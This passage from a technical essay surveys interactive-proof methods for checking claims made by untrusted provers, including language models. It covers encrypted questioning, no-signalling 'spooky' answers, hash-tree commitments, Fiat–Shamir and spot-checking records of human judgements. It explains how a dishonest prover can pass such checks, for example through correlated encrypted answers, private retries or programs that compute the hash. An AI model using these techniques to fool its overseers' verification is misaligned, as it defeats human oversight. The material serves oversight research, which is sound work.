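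Suppose one model chooses the wrong option B in four of its five runs and the other in three, with the remaining answers correct. Of the 25 pairings, 12 share the wrong answer and two are correct on both sides. The score excludes those two, so it is 12 out of 23, or 52 per cent. The paper then compares such scores with those expected from the two models' error rates and from how often the other models agree when they are wrong. If nearly every model chooses B, 52 per cent may be unremarkable.

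The bound for the cross-check holds even if the provers coordinate perfectly in advance, so shared mistakes do not weaken it. The verifier checks their answers against a rule as well as against each other. Suppose two copies claim a false total for 1,000 invoices because both misread the same one. If the verifier asks each for the total, they will agree. Instead, it can pick a random invoice, ask Prover 1 for the running totals just before and just after it, and check that they differ by the invoice amount. It then asks Prover 2 for one of those two totals, chosen at random, and checks that the provers' answers match.

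Since the final total is false, any fixed list of running totals has at least one step that doesn't match its invoice. If the verifier picks that invoice, Prover 1 must either fail the check or depart from the list, and Prover 2 exposes the change half the time. The copies therefore pass a round with probability at most 1,999/2,000. This bound is so weak that the verifier would need about 1,400 rounds for an even chance of catching them, so it would do better to read all 1,000 invoices itself.

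If the copies instead answer from a PCP with three-bit checks and an error of 1/2, a false total passes each round at most 5/6 of the time, so four rounds are enough to catch it more than half the time.

The protocol for logical formulas gives some idea of how much work strict tests require in practice. In *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*, the provers did about 150 times as much work as picosat, a standard program for solving such formulas. On formulas with up to 250 variables and 1,688 clauses, the verifier ran several orders of magnitude faster than a program that checks the whole proof.

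## Encrypted questions to a single prover

A verifier that cannot isolate two instances of a model from each other can try to question just one and hide the questions from it. The verifier encrypts each question under a different key, and the prover computes the answers without decrypting the questions. The prover may have a memory and receive all the questions of a check together, but it can't read them, so it seems unable to adjust one answer to match another.

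This requires *fully homomorphic encryption* (FHE), which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without the key. The prover can turn an encryption of x into an encryption of f(x) for any function f it could compute on x itself, and only the key holder can read the result. In the triangle test, the verifier encrypts each corner under a separate key. An honest prover applies its colouring to each encrypted corner and returns two encrypted colours, which the verifier decrypts and checks.

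A prover with unlimited computing power could break the encryption. The method can therefore give only an *argument system*, a proof protocol that is sound only against provers with limited computing power.

### One prover with two tables

In *Fast Verification of Any Remote Procedure Call*, Aiello, Bhatt and colleagues (2000) claimed that a verifier could check any claim in NP this way with one message in each direction, and with messages growing only as a power of log n. They proposed fetching the positions of a PCP by private information retrieval (PIR), a technique for reading one entry of a database without revealing which. The paper is in the printed conference proceedings, but Dodis, Halevi and colleagues (2016) note in *Spooky Encryption and its Applications* that it was withdrawn before the conference.

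The method is flawed when the verifier uses an ordinary PCP test. On the triangle, the prover can answer the first encrypted question from an all-red colouring and the second from an all-blue one, as two separated provers could, and pass every edge check. According to *Delegation for Bounded Space* (Kalai, Raz and Rothblum), Dwork, Langberg, Naor, Nissim and Reingold found a PCP for which the method fails whichever PIR scheme the verifier uses.

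A multi-prover proof suits the method better because it tests whether the answers come from one table. In the cross-check with one corner per question, a prover with two colourings fails whenever both questions are about the same corner, which happens half the time.

### What encryption does not hide

Secure encryption prevents the prover's answer to one question from revealing the other. Suppose the prover answered "red" to the first question, A, more often when the second question was B than when it was C. An attacker could then use the prover to break the encryption. Given a ciphertext that contains either B or C, the attacker encrypts A under its own key and sends both ciphertexts to the prover. It then decrypts the answer to A with that key. If the answer is "red", the other ciphertext is more likely to contain B.

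This argument fails for the relation between the two answers. The attacker must decrypt both answers to see whether the colours match, and with both keys it could read the questions themselves. So secure encryption doesn't rule out a prover whose answers each look random but match or differ depending on both questions. Dwork, Langberg and their co-authors called such behaviour "spooky", after Einstein's phrase for entanglement.

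Such answers are no-signalling, like those of the imaginary device that always wins the odd-cycle game. To define the term formally, write P(a₁, a₂ | q₁, q₂) for the probability of answers a₁ and a₂ to questions q₁ and q₂. The answers are no-signalling if, for every a₁, q₁, q₂ and q₂′,

Σ over a₂ of P(a₁, a₂ | q₁, q₂) = Σ over a₂ of P(a₁, a₂ | q₁, q₂′),

and the same holds with the two provers exchanged. For more than two provers, the definition that Rothblum (2015), in *Verifiable Outsourcing of Computation*, gives applies to every group of them. The joint distribution of a group's answers must depend only on the group's own questions.

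On the triangle, the device gives its answers with these probabilities:

| Answers | Same corner | Neighbouring corners |
|---|---:|---:|
| Red, red | 1/2 | 0 |
| Red, blue | 0 | 1/2 |
| Blue, red | 0 | 1/2 |
| Blue, blue | 1/2 | 0 |

These answers pass every check. They also satisfy the definition, because each answer on its own is red with probability 1/2 in both columns. The cross-check therefore doesn't protect against a prover that can produce them, no matter how often the verifier repeats it.

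| Source of the answers | Test | Best chance of passing one check | Twenty checks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| One fixed colouring | Edge only | 2/3 | 0.03% |
| Separated classical provers | Cross-check | 5/6 | 2.6% |
| Separated entangled provers | Cross-check | 0.933 | 25% |
| No-signalling answers | Cross-check | 1 | 100% |

The value of 2/3 comes from a different test, in which the verifier never asks about the same corner twice. On the cross-check, a fixed colouring passes all the same-corner checks and two-thirds of the others, or 5/6 of all checks.

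### An encryption scheme that allows it

Dwork, Langberg and their co-authors left open whether a prover could produce such correlations under a real encryption scheme. Dodis and colleagues showed that it can, assuming that systems of linear equations with small random errors are hard to solve. They built a scheme in which the prover can take two inputs encrypted under different keys and make the decrypted answer bits satisfy

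y₁ ⊕ y₂ = f(x₁, x₂)

for any efficiently computable f with a one-bit result, apart from a small chance of error. The symbol ⊕ stands for 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. With red as 0 and blue as 1, the rule for the triangle has exactly this form, where f is 0 for the same corner and 1 for neighbouring corners.

The trick depends on how decryption rounds numbers. Decrypting an answer gives a number modulo a large q, which the verifier rounds to 0 if it is near 0 and to 1 if it is near q/2. Earlier work had shown how to compute f on inputs encrypted under two different keys. The result comes in two parts, one for each key, whose decrypted numbers add up to f · q/2 plus a small error. Normally, the holders of the keys add the two numbers and round the sum. Dodis and colleagues noticed that rounding each number separately and comparing the bits almost always gives the same result.

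Suppose q is 1,000, the error is 3 and the corners are neighbours. The two numbers then add up to 503. If the first is 120, the second is 383. The first is nearer to 0 and the second nearer to 500, so the verifier reads "red" and "blue". If the corners are the same, the numbers add up to 3 modulo 1,000, so 120 goes with 883. Since 1,000 is the same as 0 modulo 1,000, both numbers are nearer to 0 than to 500, and the verifier reads "red" twice.

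The first number is random, so each colour on its own is a fair coin toss. The rounding goes wrong only near the midpoints. For example, 251 and 252 also add up to 503, but both round to 500 and give "blue" twice. For an error e, this failure has probability at most 2(|e| + 1)/q, which is 0.8 per cent here and can be made far smaller with a larger q. The prover therefore passes almost every check on a false claim without reading a question.

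The same attack may not work on every FHE scheme. The verifier chooses the scheme, and the one attacked here requires its keys to share some public random data. A second construction by Dodis and colleagues removes that requirement but needs much stronger assumptions. Still, keeping the questions secret through encryption does not guarantee that the verifier's protocol is sound.

Dodis and colleagues proved that any *non-malleable* encryption scheme excludes these correlations. In such a scheme, nobody can turn a ciphertext into another with related content, so even an honest prover can't compute its answers. They also built a homomorphic scheme that excludes the correlations, using short proofs that the prover computed each answer properly. They regard this construction as uninteresting for this purpose because such proofs already do what the protocol was meant to achieve.

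### Proofs that survive no-signalling answers

The alternative is to keep the encryption and change the proof. Kalai and Raz had already found a safe way to do this for single-prover proofs with several rounds. The verifier sends all its messages at once, and the ciphertext for each round contains every message up to that round, encrypted under a fresh key. In the sum-checking protocol, for example, the verifier could send the random number 7 encrypted together with its request. The prover must send its first line without being able to read the 7, and computes its second line from the encrypted number.

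Kalai and colleagues then proved more generally that if a one-round multi-prover proof is sound against all no-signalling answers, its encrypted version is sound against a single prover with limited computing power. The original proof must also remain sound when the answers signal very slightly, because encryption allows an attacker a tiny advantage. The encryption must withstand attackers whose running time grows exponentially with the total length of the answers.

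Adding provers can make a test sound in this stronger sense. Suppose the triangle has one prover for each corner. The verifier picks a random edge, asks the provers at its two ends for their colours and sends the third a blank question. If the answers are no-signalling, the two colours have the same joint distribution as if the verifier had asked all three provers. Three corners in two colours can differ on at most two of the three edges, so the provers pass at most 2/3 of the time, the same limit as for a fixed colouring. In the encrypted version, the verifier sends three ciphertexts, and the prover cannot tell which one is blank.

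This test needs a prover for every position in the proof, so it is impractical for long proofs. Kalai, Raz and Rothblum (2013), in *How to Delegate Computations*, showed that for a deterministic computation of t steps, the number of provers needed grows only as a power of log t. The verifier's running time is the length of the input times a power of log t, and the honest prover's is polynomial in t.

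The main obstacle to such a proof is that the answers don't come from a single table. Rothblum describes the computation as a circuit, a network of simple operations arranged in layers. If a prover convinces the verifier, its answers about any one operation are almost always consistent with each other. With a fixed table, one could add up the small chances of error and conclude that the whole circuit is probably right. But no-signalling answers have a separate distribution for each small set of questions, so the probability that every operation is right at once is undefined.

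One could instead work backwards from the output. Each value depends on two earlier ones, so the bound on the error roughly doubles at every layer. With an error of one in a billion per operation, the bound is useless after 30 layers. The earlier version of the proof used enough provers to cover a whole layer, so that errors add up instead of doubling. With 1,000 layers of 100 operations each, the same error rate gives a total error of about 1 in 10,000. That version needed roughly as many provers as the computation has bits of memory, a requirement that the later paper removed.

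The repair covers every claim that a deterministic program can decide in polynomial time. If the prover may take exponential time, it covers exactly EXP, the problems a deterministic program can solve in exponential time. It cannot go beyond EXP because the rules for no-signalling answers are linear equations and inequalities. On the triangle, there are nine pairs of questions with four pairs of answers each, so a computer can find the best strategy by solving a linear program with 36 unknown probabilities. For larger proofs, the linear program is exponentially large, but a deterministic computer can still solve it in exponential time, while there is no similar method for finding the best fixed table.

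A verifier could thus use the repaired method to check that a given program outputs 84, but not, in general, that a theorem has a proof of at most 100 pages. Claims of the second kind define NP, which Aiello and colleagues had aimed to cover. Similarly, a program can quickly decide whether a drawing has a two-colouring, so the repaired method covers the claim about the triangle, using a more elaborate proof than the cross-check. No fast method is known for three-colouring, and the simple cross-check fails there too, against the same kind of random answers.

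Rothblum also cites Gentry and Wichs, who ruled out the usual kind of security proof for one-round protocols that cover all of NP. Dwork, Naor and Rothblum wrote in *Spooky Interaction and Its Discontents* (2016) that such short arguments for NP had "proved elusive, despite extensive efforts".

### A language model that cannot read its prompt

Using this method with a language model would require the server to run the whole model on encrypted input for every question. A verifier with its own copy of the weights has no reason to encrypt its questions, because stateless calls already give it a fixed oracle. Encryption would be useful for questioning a model on a server that someone else controls.

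Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, measured the time and memory needed for one encrypted pass through a model. The server holds the model's 8 billion weights unencrypted. A prompt of 128 tokens took 366.4 seconds and 58.9 GiB of memory on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. An earlier method took 1,651.9 seconds for the same task. At the faster speed, the 40 questions in twenty rounds of the triangle cross-check would take about four hours, and a prover with spooky answers could still pass every round.

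Generating further tokens takes less computation if the server keeps its encrypted intermediate results. *Cachemir* (2026) uses this technique and reports 1.61 minutes per token for the same model on graphics processors, so a 100-token answer would take about 2.7 hours. An unencrypted model of this size usually produces dozens of tokens a second, which makes the encrypted version thousands of times slower.

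Longer answers pose another problem because a model uses each token it produces as input for the next, and the server cannot look up an encrypted token's numerical representation in the usual way. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) describes this problem and proposes arranging the vocabulary so that words with similar meanings are neighbours, which makes the output less sensitive to encryption noise. This may be good enough for ordinary prose, but in a colouring test "red" and "blue" could easily be neighbours, and confusing them would make an honest prover fail.

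Encrypted inference also has a different goal from a proof protocol. Fan and colleagues want to keep the user's prompt private and assume that the server follows its instructions. A dishonest prover could answer without running the model, so soundness would have to come from a proof that withstands no-signalling answers. They also treat the prompt's length as public. If a question about position 7 has fewer tokens than one about position 1,000,000, the verifier must pad both to the same length or the server will learn something about the position.

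Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024. Companies rarely publish the size of their frontier models, but the largest open-weight models have a trillion weights or more. Many of these use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Encryption hides from the server which weights a token needs, so the server would have to use all of them. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a trillion-weight model would need more than three hours per token at *Cachemir*'s speed. A reasoning model of that size that wrote 1,000 tokens before answering would take about 140 days per question.

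## Hashing the whole proof before the questions

A verifier can require the whole proof before it chooses its questions, instead of hiding the questions from the prover. The prover sends a file, and the verifier stores it before randomly choosing which positions to read. The stored file is a fixed oracle, so the PCP guarantee applies without cryptography, even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

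A stored colouring of the triangle is fixed, so it passes each check with probability at most 2/3. The verifier can pick the edges for all its checks at once, because it reads the colours directly from the file and no prover sees the questions.

### Storing what a model has written

Storing the whole text is enough for most of what a language model actually writes. A model that produces 100 tokens a second for ten hours writes about 2.7 million words. The file takes up roughly 16 megabytes, which is easy to store, but a person reading 250 words a minute would need 180 hours to get through it. A PCP is useful here because it reduces how much has to be read.

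Once the verifier has the file, the model plays no further part in the check and can't change the text, even if it has a memory or shares a server with its copies. The verifier loses this advantage if it asks the model for explanations. In the earlier debate about the primes up to 10, the dishonest debater could have written down its whole argument and still chosen the meaning of "between" after the challenge. Storing a text fixes its words but not the meanings of ambiguous ones, so the file should include any definitions the verifier will need.

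A verifier that only needs to catch common errors can sample ordinary text with no PCP encoding. If 5 per cent of the lines are wrong, a random sample of 100 lines will include at least one wrong line 99.4 per cent of the time.

### A short code for a long proof

When a program generates the proof, the file can be hard to send, because a PCP can easily run to billions of symbols. The prover can instead keep the proof and send a short code computed from it.

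A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length, often 32 bytes. A *collision* is two different texts with the same code. Collisions must exist, because there are more texts than codes, but with a good 32-byte hash function it takes about 2^128 attempts to find one by trial and error. A prover that has sent the code therefore can't later produce a different text that matches it. Gemini suggested a commitment of this kind during its game of Hangman. The player could have computed the code of every six-letter word in the dictionary, so Gemini would have needed to add a long random string to its word to keep it secret. A proof doesn't need the random string, because it doesn't have to be secret.

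A single code for the whole proof has a drawback: to check one position against it, the verifier would need the entire text. A *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, avoids this by hashing the text in pairs. For the triangle, the prover writes the three colours and a blank in a row and computes

u = H(A, B), v = H(C, blank), root = H(u, v),

where H is the hash function. It sends only the root. If the verifier later asks for B, the prover sends B's colour together with A's colour and v. The verifier computes u and then the root, and compares the result with the root it already has. The values that the prover supplies for this purpose are the *path* of the position, and a position with a valid path is *open*.

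In 1992, Kilian, in *A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments*, combined hash trees with PCPs. Barak and Goldreich (2008), in *Universal Arguments and their Applications*, give the steps of his construction:

1. The verifier picks a hash function at random from a public family and sends it to the prover.
2. The prover writes out the PCP, builds the tree and sends the root and the number of levels.
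3. The verifier tosses its coins and sends the results, which determine the positions to open.
4. The prover sends the symbols at those positions, with their paths.
5. The verifier recomputes every path up to the root and runs the PCP test on the symbols.

The verifier picks the hash function because somebody might already know a collision in a function that never changed.

For a proof of 2^30 (about a billion) symbols, the tree has 30 levels. The prover supplies one 32-byte neighbouring value at each level, so each path takes 960 bytes. If each PCP check reads three symbols and has an error of 1/2, a hundred checks open 300 positions and reduce the PCP's error to 2^(−100). The paths for those positions total 288 kilobytes. The prover has to compute about a billion hashes, which takes less than two minutes at ten million a second. The leaves can hold any data, including a model's weights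 or a record of human judgements.

### Rewinding the prover

Suppose a prover sends the root and then answers "red, blue" on every edge of the triangle. It must open B as blue when the verifier picks AB and as red when the verifier picks BC. The two paths start from different colours but end at the same root, so somewhere along them the prover has found a collision, two different inputs to the hash function that give the same output.

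The general proof uses a thought experiment called *rewinding*. Someone saves the prover's state just after it has sent the root, lets the verifier run one check, and notes the answers. They then restore the saved state and run another check, as in the branching test for language models. After enough repetitions, every position the prover is willing to open has a most common value. These values form a fixed text π, which depends only on the prover's state when it sent the root. Hence

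Pr[the verifier accepts a false claim] ≤ ε + η,

where ε is the error of the PCP and η is the probability that the prover opens some position with a valid path but a value different from π.

If η were large, we could find collisions by rewinding the prover. We would run checks until the prover opened a position with an unusual value, then restore its earlier state and ask about the same position again until it gave the usual value. Nobody can find collisions in a good hash function in a reasonable time, so η must be tiny. The real verifier never rewinds the prover; this thought experiment only shows that a prover who cheats successfully could also break the hash function.

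Barak and Goldreich improved this argument for very long proofs. Earlier versions compared the prover's answers over the entire tree, so the search for a collision could take time proportional to the tree's size. With a huge tree, the argument worked only if the hash function could withstand unusually powerful attackers. Barak and Goldreich look at one position at a time, which makes the search much faster and lets them assume only ordinary collision resistance. This requires a way to draw a random check that includes a given position. On the triangle, if the position is B, that means choosing at random between AB and BC. They show that standard PCPs also allow this.

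Kilian's protocol is an argument system, meaning that it is sound only against provers with limited computing power. A 32-byte root has 2^256 possible values, and there are far more texts of a billion symbols, so a prover with unlimited computing power could find two texts with the same root and answer each question from whichever text suited it. Barak and Goldreich think this restriction is unavoidable when the messages are so short. If such a protocol were sound against unlimited provers, a computer could solve every problem in NP within the same polynomial limit on memory.

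This restriction is easier to accept for language models than the need to keep two instances apart. With a hash tree, the verifier needs only a secure hash function and random positions that the prover cannot predict when it sends the root.

### Committing in several rounds

Many newer systems let the prover commit more than once, in what cryptographers call an *interactive oracle proof*. In each round, the prover hashes a long message and sends the root, and the verifier replies with random numbers. The prover can use these numbers in its next message, as in the sum-checking protocol, but can't change earlier messages. At the end, the verifier opens a few positions in each message, which is by then a fixed oracle.

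The extra rounds can save a lot of work. Suppose a thousand long columns of numbers must all pass the same test, and that sums and constant multiples of passing columns also pass. The verifier can send random multipliers, which the prover uses to combine the columns into one before committing to it. The verifier then tests only the combined column and checks a few of its entries against the originals.

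With two columns, the prover might add r times the second column to the first. If r is 7, the entries 4 and 9 combine to give 67. A prover that knew r in advance could put an error of 7 in the first column and an error of −1 in the second, which would cancel because 7 + 7·(−1) = 0. The combined column would then look correct. If the prover must send the roots of both columns before the verifier draws r from 0 to 99, these errors cancel only one time in a hundred.

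Practical systems open as few positions as possible, and some designers have relied on unproven conjectures about error-correcting codes to decide how many are enough. Fenzi and Sanso (2025), in *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured*, found that some of these systems that do arithmetic with a small set of numbers give weaker guarantees than the conjectures implied. A verifier can compensate for a higher error by opening more positions, if the error is known.

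### Questions computed from the root

Kilian's protocol needs a verifier present to send the random positions, so a prover would have to repeat the exchange a thousand times to convince a thousand readers. Micali removed the exchange by letting the prover compute the positions itself, as a hash of the root. The prover publishes the root and the opened positions, and any reader can recompute the hash to confirm that the prover opened the right ones. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (2008), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, trace this idea to Kilian's protocol and to the *Fiat–Shamir transformation*, which replaces a verifier's coin tosses with the output of a hash function.

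The prover still has to choose the root before it can learn the positions, but it can now try again in private. If the proof would fail the checks at those positions, the prover changes one symbol and gets a new root with new positions. With twenty checks and an error of 1/2 in each, a live verifier accepts a false claim about once in a million conversations. Under Fiat–Shamir, the prover can make a million attempts on its own computer within minutes and publish only the successful one. Using 128 checks makes this impractical, because the prover would need about 2^128 attempts, which would take ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

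*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) gives the general condition for multi-round protocols, state-restoration soundness. The original protocol must be sound even against a prover that can return to an earlier point and ask for new coin tosses. If it is, the Fiat–Shamir version is secure in the *random oracle model*, an idealised setting in which the hash function is a random function that anyone can query.

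A real hash function, however, has a short program that everyone can read, and Canetti and colleagues showed that this difference can make a scheme insecure. If a program is run on its own code, a random function applied to that code will almost never give the same output, but a hash function always will if the program is the one that computes it. Using this fact and Micali's proofs, they constructed signature and encryption schemes that are secure with a random function and insecure with every real hash function. They called these schemes "unnatural" and did not claim that any scheme already in the literature had the same flaw.

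In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov found such a flaw in protocols already in use. Their paper, *How to Prove False Statements*, attacks arguments based on a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum for checking the output of a computation. Some systems that protect blockchains use such arguments. The attack works for every hash function, but the prover must be able to choose the program whose output it proves and include the hash function in that program.

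In a simplified version, the prover commits to a secret input, and the program takes that input and outputs two numbers. The verifier treats these as the heights of a straight line at 0 and 1, and checks the line at one further point r. Under Fiat–Shamir, r is a hash of the prover's commitment. The program can compute the same hash from its input, and it outputs r and r − 1.

Suppose r is 7. The outputs are 7 and 6, so the line through them is 7 − x. The prover falsely claims that both outputs are 0, which would make the line 0 everywhere. The true line is also 0 at x = 7. The verifier checks only that point, so the prover can carry out the rest of the protocol honestly and the false claim passes. A verifier that chose its point at random would almost certainly pick one where the two lines differ, because the program could not compute r in advance.

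Khovratovich and his co-authors suggested allowing only programs that are too simple to compute the hash function. In *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (2025), Arnon and Yogev instead set out to repair the transformation so that it resists attackers who can read the hash function's code. Fenzi later extended the attack to systems in which a program generates the statement to be proved, including variants of the proof systems Spartan and Aurora. In the vulnerable versions, the first question depends on the program but not on the statement it generates. A dishonest prover can therefore prepare its answers first and have the program generate a statement that fits them. Fenzi proved that hashing the generated statement before the first question removes this weakness.

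Security researchers disagreed about how much the 2025 attack matters. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls it exciting in theory but expects no practical break, because the situations it exploits are "still highly contrived". Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) puts more weight on the danger that idealised models can make people confident in schemes that are insecure in the real world. Fiat–Shamir remains in general use, and in August 2026 Orrù published *Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, a new draft of a technical specification for it.

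Both views are reasonable, because the attack defeats ordinary protocols but requires unusual programs. A company that proves the output of a fixed payroll program written by somebody else has little opportunity to use the attack. A language model that writes a program and then proves what the program outputs is in the attacker's position. Its overseer can avoid the problem by sending random positions itself, as in Kilian's original protocol. Fiat–Shamir is useful mainly when the proof has to convince people who did not take part in that exchange.

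### Arguments too long to hash

To compute the root, the prover has to go through the entire proof. But some arguments exist only implicitly, meaning that a model could answer a question about any part but could never write out the whole. Suppose every step of an argument rests on ten smaller steps, for thirty levels. The bottom level has 10^30 steps, or about 2^100. A path in a hash tree of that size would be only 3,200 bytes, so the verifier's work would still be easy. But at a billion billion hashes a second, the prover would need about 40,000 years to compute the root.

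The same difficulty appears in Barak and Goldreich's work. Their protocol covers any claim that a given program, with the help of some hint, accepts a given input within t steps. The verifier's running time grows with the number of digits in t, but the honest prover's grows with the number of steps the program actually takes. They point out the strange consequence that, for some true claims, the honest prover needs more time than the security proof allows dishonest provers.

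A model that answers questions about an implicit argument therefore can't use a hash tree to show that its answers were fixed in advance. It could commit to the part it has written, but the verifier would need one of the other methods, such as stateless calls, for everything below that part.

### Fixed text without a PCP encoding

Commitment stops a prover from changing its text but doesn't make errors in the text easier to find. If one line in 10,000 is false and the proof has no PCP encoding, 100 random checks find that line only 1 per cent of the time. Contradictions are even harder to find, because two conflicting lines may each look correct alone, and perhaps only one of the roughly 50 million pairs of lines conflicts.

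An error-correcting code does not solve this problem, because a text with a false line also has a valid encoding. Barak and Goldreich apply such a code before hashing in part of their work, so that any two different texts differ at a large share of the leaves. Checking a single random leaf is then quite likely to reveal that somebody has swapped one text for another. A PCP must also encode the rules that make a proof correct, so that breaking a rule anywhere causes many checks to fail.

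This method requires rules precise enough for a computer to apply. Chen and colleagues note that the classical results on interactive proofs assume a computation with a well-defined mathematical description. They contrast this with a long legal contract written by a language model, where human judgement decides whether each passage is correct. Nobody has shown how to encode ordinary-language claims like these as a PCP.

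A model could translate its argument into the formal language of a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The PCP theorem would then apply to the translated claim. For most such proofs, though, the verifier wouldn't need a PCP, because the proof assistant can check the whole proof with little computation. Somebody would still have to judge whether the formal claim means the same as the original sentence. If the model translates a contract's "reasonable notice" as "at least 14 days", a flawless proof may still not answer the question the parties care about.

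## A committed record of human judgements

A verifier can leave judgements to a human, instead of translating them into a formal language, and check only a few of them. Chen and colleagues study a model that outputs a claimed result of a long computation in which many steps consult a human. The *record* lists every question put to the human and every answer. The verifier has the program, but it can consult the human only a few times, so it can't produce the record itself. The same theory covers other black boxes, such as a database that charges for each query.

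### Why a black box needs an extra assumption

At the end of the sum-checking protocol, the verifier could compute h(7, 40) itself because it had a formula for h, even though the claim concerned only points where x and y are 0 or 1. A lawyer can say whether passage 7 of a contract is acceptable, but nobody has a formula that extends the lawyer's judgement to points that don't correspond to any passage. The classical protocols therefore fail at the steps that consult the lawyer.

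A protocol *relativizes* if its guarantees hold no matter which black box the computation consults. Chen and colleagues cite the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, which says that an interactive proof has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

No efficient protocol can do this for every computation. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that, for black boxes that give random answers, some computations of t steps require the verifier to make a number of queries that grows in proportion to t. More rounds of conversation don't help, and neither does assuming that dishonest provers have limited computing power.

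A simplified version of their argument uses a computation that asks a human 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is even. Suppose the answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses, the number of yeses is actually odd, and the verifier can ask the human 50 of the questions. A dishonest prover picks one question at random, pretends the human gave the opposite answer, and otherwise behaves like an honest prover. Unless the verifier asks the human that question, it sees exactly what it would see if the human had given the opposite answer and the prover were honest. It asks that question at most 5 per cent of the time. A verifier that always accepts honest provers therefore accepts the false claim that the number is even at least 95 per cent of the time on average. Limiting the dishonest prover's computing power makes no difference, because it does no more work than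 an honest one.

### Robust computations

Chen and colleagues get round this result by considering only *ε-robust* computations. A computation with ℓ consultations is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most εℓ of the answers in its record are wrong. Any record that supports a false result must therefore contain more than εℓ wrong answers.

Suppose a computation uses 10,000 of the human's judgements and reports whether most are yeses. If the human would say yes to 4,000, a record must contain at least 1,001 wrong answers to show a majority of yeses, so the computation is 0.1-robust in this case. If the human would say yes to 4,990, 11 wrong answers are enough to change the result. Chen and colleagues require robustness on every input of a given length, which a plain majority vote fails because some votes are close. Guan and colleagues require it only for the input in question.

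The definition needs more care when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the first question is whether English law governs a contract, and the answer determines the next 500 questions. If a record has the wrong first answer, all 500 later questions may differ from those in the true record, even if the human would agree with every later answer. Chen and colleagues count this as one error. They divide the consultations into levels, with questions at each level depending only on earlier levels. After any change at one level, they work out the new questions at the next level and fill in the human's true answers before allowing further changes. Only the changes count towards the limit of εℓ.

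Robustness makes a spot check useful. If more than a fraction ε of the answers in a fixed record are wrong, the probability that k randomly chosen answers are all right is less than

(1 − ε)^k.

With ε = 0.01, 69 checks miss such a record at most about half the time, 299 checks miss it at most about 5 per cent of the time, and about 1,375 checks miss it less than one time in a million. These numbers are the same whether the record has 100,000 entries or 100 million.

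### Entries from a record that was never fixed

Besides spot-checking the answers, the verifier must check that the record leads to the claimed result, because a prover could list 10,000 correct answers and then miscount them. To do this without reading the whole record, Chen and colleagues use an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the verifier exchanges messages with the prover and then reads a few positions of a long input. The verifier is likely to reject if the input differs in more than a fraction ε of its positions from every input that has the required property. When the claim is false and the computation is robust, the true record is this far from every record that would support the claim.

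These proofs assume that the verifier can read the input reliably, but here it has to get the entries from the prover, which can lie.

If no question depends on an earlier answer, the verifier can catch such lies directly. The program and its input determine every question, so the prover can use an ordinary interactive proof to show that it has stated the questions correctly. The verifier then asks the human the same questions and compares the answers. The prover doesn't need to commit to anything, because the input and the human determine the whole record.

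When consultations are sequential, an ordinary interactive proof can't confirm a later question, because that question depends on the human's earlier answers. Chen and colleagues first consider adding a second proof of proximity, with the first-level record as its input. This proof shows that the second-level questions follow from *some* record close to the true first-level record. But there may be many such records, and the prover can choose among them after the verifier has requested specific second-level entries.

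The triangle test shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the first level has 999 yes-or-no judgements, 333 for each corner. An even number of yeses makes a corner red, and an odd number makes it blue. The answer to each second-level question is the colour of one corner, and the prover claims that the two ends of every edge have different colours. That claim is false whatever the human answers, so wrong answers can't change the true result. But changing a single judgement changes the colour of a corner.

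If the verifier asks for the questions about A and B, the prover makes A red and B blue, which is supported by a record that differs from the true one in at most two of 999 places. If the verifier asks about B and C, the prover makes B red and C blue, which is supported by a different nearby record. The prover passes the check on every edge, even though no single record supports all its answers. Although the computation as a whole is robust, the part that works out each second-level question is not.

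### Checksums

The first repair makes the prover choose one nearby record. Before anything else, the prover sends a *checksum* for each level, which is a list of numbers computed from that level's record. Each proof of proximity must then also show that the nearby record has the right checksum. Chen and colleagues choose the checksums so that no two records close to the true one share a checksum. In the triangle example, the prover must stick to one colouring, so it again passes at most 2/3 of the time, apart from the small error of the proofs.

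When a record can differ from the true one in at most one place, two numbers are enough. If the answers are m₁, m₂ and so on, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the prover sends

s = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + … and t = m₁ + 2m₂ + 3m₃ + ….

Suppose the true answers are 1, 0, 1, 1, which give s = 3 and t = 8. Changing one of the four answers gives (s, t) = (2, 7), (4, 10), (2, 5) or (2, 4). These pairs are all different, but three of them have s = 2, so the sum s alone would not distinguish those three.

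This is only a weak commitment, because very different records can share a checksum. The answers 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 0 both give s = 2 and t = 5, but they differ in all four places, so they can't both be within one change of the true record. The proof of proximity ensures that the prover's record is close to the true one, and the checksum then determines which of the close records it is.

No two nearby records have the same checksum, so the protocol is sound against any prover, however much computing power it has. The message is longer, though, because a checksum that allows for ρ changes needs at least 2ρ numbers. For a million answers with ε = 0.01, that is at least 20,000 numbers.

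The record the prover fixes this way may still contain some wrong answers. For the proof to work, the total change across all d levels must stay within the limit that robustness allows. Chen and colleagues divide this limit equally between the levels. Each level then gets a stricter test, which increases the number of consultations roughly in proportion to d.

### A hash of the record

In the second repair, the prover works out the whole record and sends the root of its hash tree before the verifier chooses any positions. The prover uses Kilian's protocol to show that it knows a record with this root that leads to the claimed result. The verifier then picks 2/ε random positions, the prover opens them, and the verifier asks the human the questions at those positions.

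The root fixes all levels at once, so sequential consultations need no special treatment. With ε = 0.01, the verifier consults the human 200 times. A record with more than 1 per cent wrong answers then passes at most about 13.5 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues state a more cautious bound of 1/2, which easily covers the tiny chance that the prover breaks the hash function. Over seven runs, or 1,400 consultations, the chance that such a record passes every spot check falls below one in a million.

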